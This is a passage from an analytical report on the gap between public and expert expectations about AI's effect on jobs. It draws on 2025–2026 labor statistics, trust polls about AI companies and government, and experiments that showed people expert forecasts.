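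For these reasons, the study is better evidence of how large a change economists expect than of what the public believes. Asking one random sample of people both Pew's question and the numerical one would be a good way to find out what the public believes.

### US labor data by late 2026

Official figures showed weak hiring but no broad loss of jobs. Payrolls grew by 165,000 in October 2026 in the first estimate (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). They then fell by 6,000 in November, and the government removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.0% in November (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026), down from 4.6% a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*,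 2025), although the rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. National totals could hide losses in particular groups, and the clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In research summarized by Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no steeper at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something other than AI may have caused it.

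## Whose forecasts about AI and jobs the public trusts

Pew did not ask people whose forecasts about AI and jobs they trust, so the gap between the public and AI experts does not show that the public rejects expert forecasts. Pew also surveyed the public months before it published the experts' answers, so respondents could hardly have been rejecting those forecasts.

Other pollsters have asked many questions about trust and AI, but trust can refer to someone's knowledge, motives or ability to manage AI. A person may believe that the head of an AI company knows what the technology will do to jobs, yet suspect him of hiding what he knows or doubt that he can keep the technology under control. Knowledge and motives matter most when deciding whether to believe a forecast, but pollsters have asked far more about motives and management than about knowledge.

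### Motives

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes, while 37% said no and 54% said they did not know enough to answer. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The questions are too different to show that distrust grew. Quinnipiac also did not specify in the later question what the leaders might be trusted to do, so some people may have been thinking of competence instead of motives.

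CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll that asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers as top motives. Smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances and making tasks simpler. Many people evidently think the companies have several of these motives.

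The public is also suspicious when AI companies propose rules for themselves. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 43% of Americans in June 2026 thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public.

### Managing the technology

Experts and the public have similarly low confidence in how US companies and the government handle AI. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. They also found that 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

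Later polls had similar results. Gallup reports that 27% of the public trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll about nine prominent AI leaders. A majority of respondents distrusted each one to act responsibly, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. All these questions use the word "responsibly", which can refer to both good intentions and competence. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll asked more directly about managing AI and found little confidence in either political party to do so, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

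Two surveys compared public trust in possible decision-makers on AI. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, had YouGov ask 51,993 people in late 2025 whom they trust to decide how AI is developed and used. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults a similar question in May 2026.

| Trusted to make decisions about AI | Anthropic survey (%) | Morning Consult survey (%) |
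| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent experts or scientists | 43 | 54 |
| Federal government or Congress | 20 | 36 |
| State governments | 19 (with local government) | 41 |
| International bodies | 20 | not reported |
| General public | not reported | 47 |
| AI companies | 15 | not reported |

Morning Consult's figure for scientists combines "a lot" and "some" trust. For the chief executives of AI companies, the published results include only the shares of respondents who trust them a lot (13%) and not at all (34%). Independent experts are the most trusted group in both surveys, though the word "independent" probably raises their ratings.

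### Knowledge

The poll that came closest to asking about knowledge covered AI safety rather than jobs. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whom they most trusted for guidance on it. AI researchers at universities and international bodies ranked highest, and one in five adults trusted nobody. University researchers are also the largest group in Pew's expert sample, so people seem relatively willing to listen to the kind of expert whose forecast differs from their own.

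ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted between 2023 and 2025. Americans viewed AI scientists with more suspicion than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they were concerned that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. A person could have this concern and still think AI scientists know their subject very well.

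None of these polls reports a figure for economists, so they cannot show whether people would rather hear about jobs from an economist or an AI researcher.

### Distrust, ignorance or other experts

Distrust may have some effect on what people expect. CBS News found that people who doubt the government will ensure appropriate use of AI are especially likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. But many experts share this distrust of the government (53%, compared with 62% of the public). If experts and members of the public with the same view of the government gave the same answers about jobs, this 9-point difference could produce a gap of at most 9 points in those answers, even if every doubter expected fewer jobs and nobody else did. The actual gap was 25 points. Distrust of AI companies could explain even less, because the two groups differ by only 4 points.

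A simpler possibility is that most people do not know what experts forecast. They might have had a general idea of what AI researchers or economists think even without seeing the answers of Pew's experts, but the pollsters did not ask them to guess.

The public may be listening to different experts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked people how many occupations on a list were at risk of automation in the next two decades. Non-experts named significantly more than AI or robotics specialists did. Their median was 37, the same number that the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had labeled as at risk when building their widely reported forecast. The equal totals could be a coincidence.

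The heads of AI companies have made some of the most alarming forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that he suggested unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted whole classes of jobs will vanish. In June 2026 Anthropic described a policy framework for limiting job losses and supporting workers.

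Amodei's warning came nine months after Pew surveyed the public, so it cannot explain the 64%. It may have contributed to the later rise in pessimism, even though about 75% of respondents in the CNBC poll distrusted him. A person who thinks AI companies want to replace workers could take the warning as a statement of their plans, while a skeptic could dismiss it as advertising for a powerful product. The polls do not show which reaction is more common.

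### Different stakes

AI experts are much more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them. McClain and colleagues found that 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

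Evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that workers do not simply base their forecasts for the whole country on the risk to their own jobs. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) uses a 2019 survey of 5,147 people in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. The kind of job people had was strongly related to how much they worried about becoming unemployed themselves, but not to whether they expected overall unemployment to rise. In the United States, political views mattered more, and people on the left were more worried about overall unemployment than people on the right.

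Experts' stake in AI could still bias their forecasts. People who have built careers on AI have reason to believe it will do good, and may be uncomfortable predicting that it will put others out of work. Their views of companies offer slight evidence of such bias. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But this gap may also exist because people who already trust companies are more willing to work for them.

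However, half of the experts were willing to predict fewer jobs for software engineers, an occupation close to their own. This doesn't rule out bias, because people who design AI systems may expect to prosper while ordinary programmers lose work. The experts also showed little sign of defending the AI industry, since twice as many expected fewer jobs overall as expected more.

In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI at work every day were also less likely to worry about job loss (54%) than those who never used it (70%). Using AI may reassure people by showing them its limits, or people who like AI may use it more. The share who were worried was nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no more than a high school education.

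### What happens when people see the evidence

Arntz and colleagues also tested whether research changes people's minds. They randomly chose some respondents to read a text, while a control group read nothing. The text said that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. It cited a study of 17 advanced economies, which found that hours worked had stayed the same as the use of robots grew.

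The text reduced worry about higher unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, with a somewhat larger effect in the United States. Technological pessimists accounted for most of the drop. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would lower the share expecting fewer jobs from 64% to about 58%, a little under a quarter of the way to the experts' 39%. The change was modest, but it came from one short text, and people had not gone back to their earlier views when surveyed again. Among the people who rated the information they had read, 87% found it trustworthy and 82% helpful. Many people had apparently not heard the argument before and were willing to believe it.

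However, the text described past research, not a forecast. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested forecasts on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group saw no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts together increased concern about technological unemployment, but nearer dates generally did not increase it more than distant ones.

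Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on its own. The researchers suggested that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent change. That is plausible, since 2026 was less than two years away, but they did not measure credibility.

People also respond to information about particular occupations. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) found that workers on average underestimated how easily machines could take over their occupation. Telling them the estimated risk made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to train. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports that German employers revised their beliefs about automation after comparing their own estimates with expert assessments, which covered only what machines could technically do in jobs such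 as tax clerk and auditor.

The four experiments suggest that people take expert information into account, whether it is reassuring or alarming. But none of them showed people what AI experts or economists expect to happen to the total number of jobs. Researchers could test the effect of such forecasts directly by telling a random half of a sample that 39% of the experts expect fewer jobs, then asking everyone the jobs question.

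### Economists or AI researchers?

People who want to follow the experts still have to choose which ones. The case for economists is that they study how employment responds to new technology. According to Arntz and colleagues, most research on earlier automation found no net effect on employment or a slightly positive one. Economists also know what else affects the labor market. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that many of them blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment and regard companies' claims that AI caused layoffs as a smokescreen.

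The case for trusting AI researchers' forecasts is that the past may be a poor guide to machines that can do most of what people do. Arntz and colleagues themselves caution that existing studies reflect past developments and that the effects of the latest AI remain largely unknown. Beliefs about the technology also affect forecasts about work. In the 2017 survey, people who expected machines to match humans in most professions sooner also thought more occupations were at risk, so an economist who underestimates AI could be badly wrong about which jobs will disappear.

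But AI researchers have not been reliable judges of their own field's speed. The median AI expert in that survey gave such machines a 90% chance of arriving only by 2109, which looks very cautious after the progress since then. Economists have considered fast progress, and in the study by Karger and colleagues they forecast much smaller effects than Amodei did, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

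It therefore makes sense to rely on AI researchers about whether a machine will be able to drive a truck, and to give economists more weight on the total number of jobs. The economists' views still deserve only limited weight, since most of the senior economists polled in May 2026 said they were uncertain.
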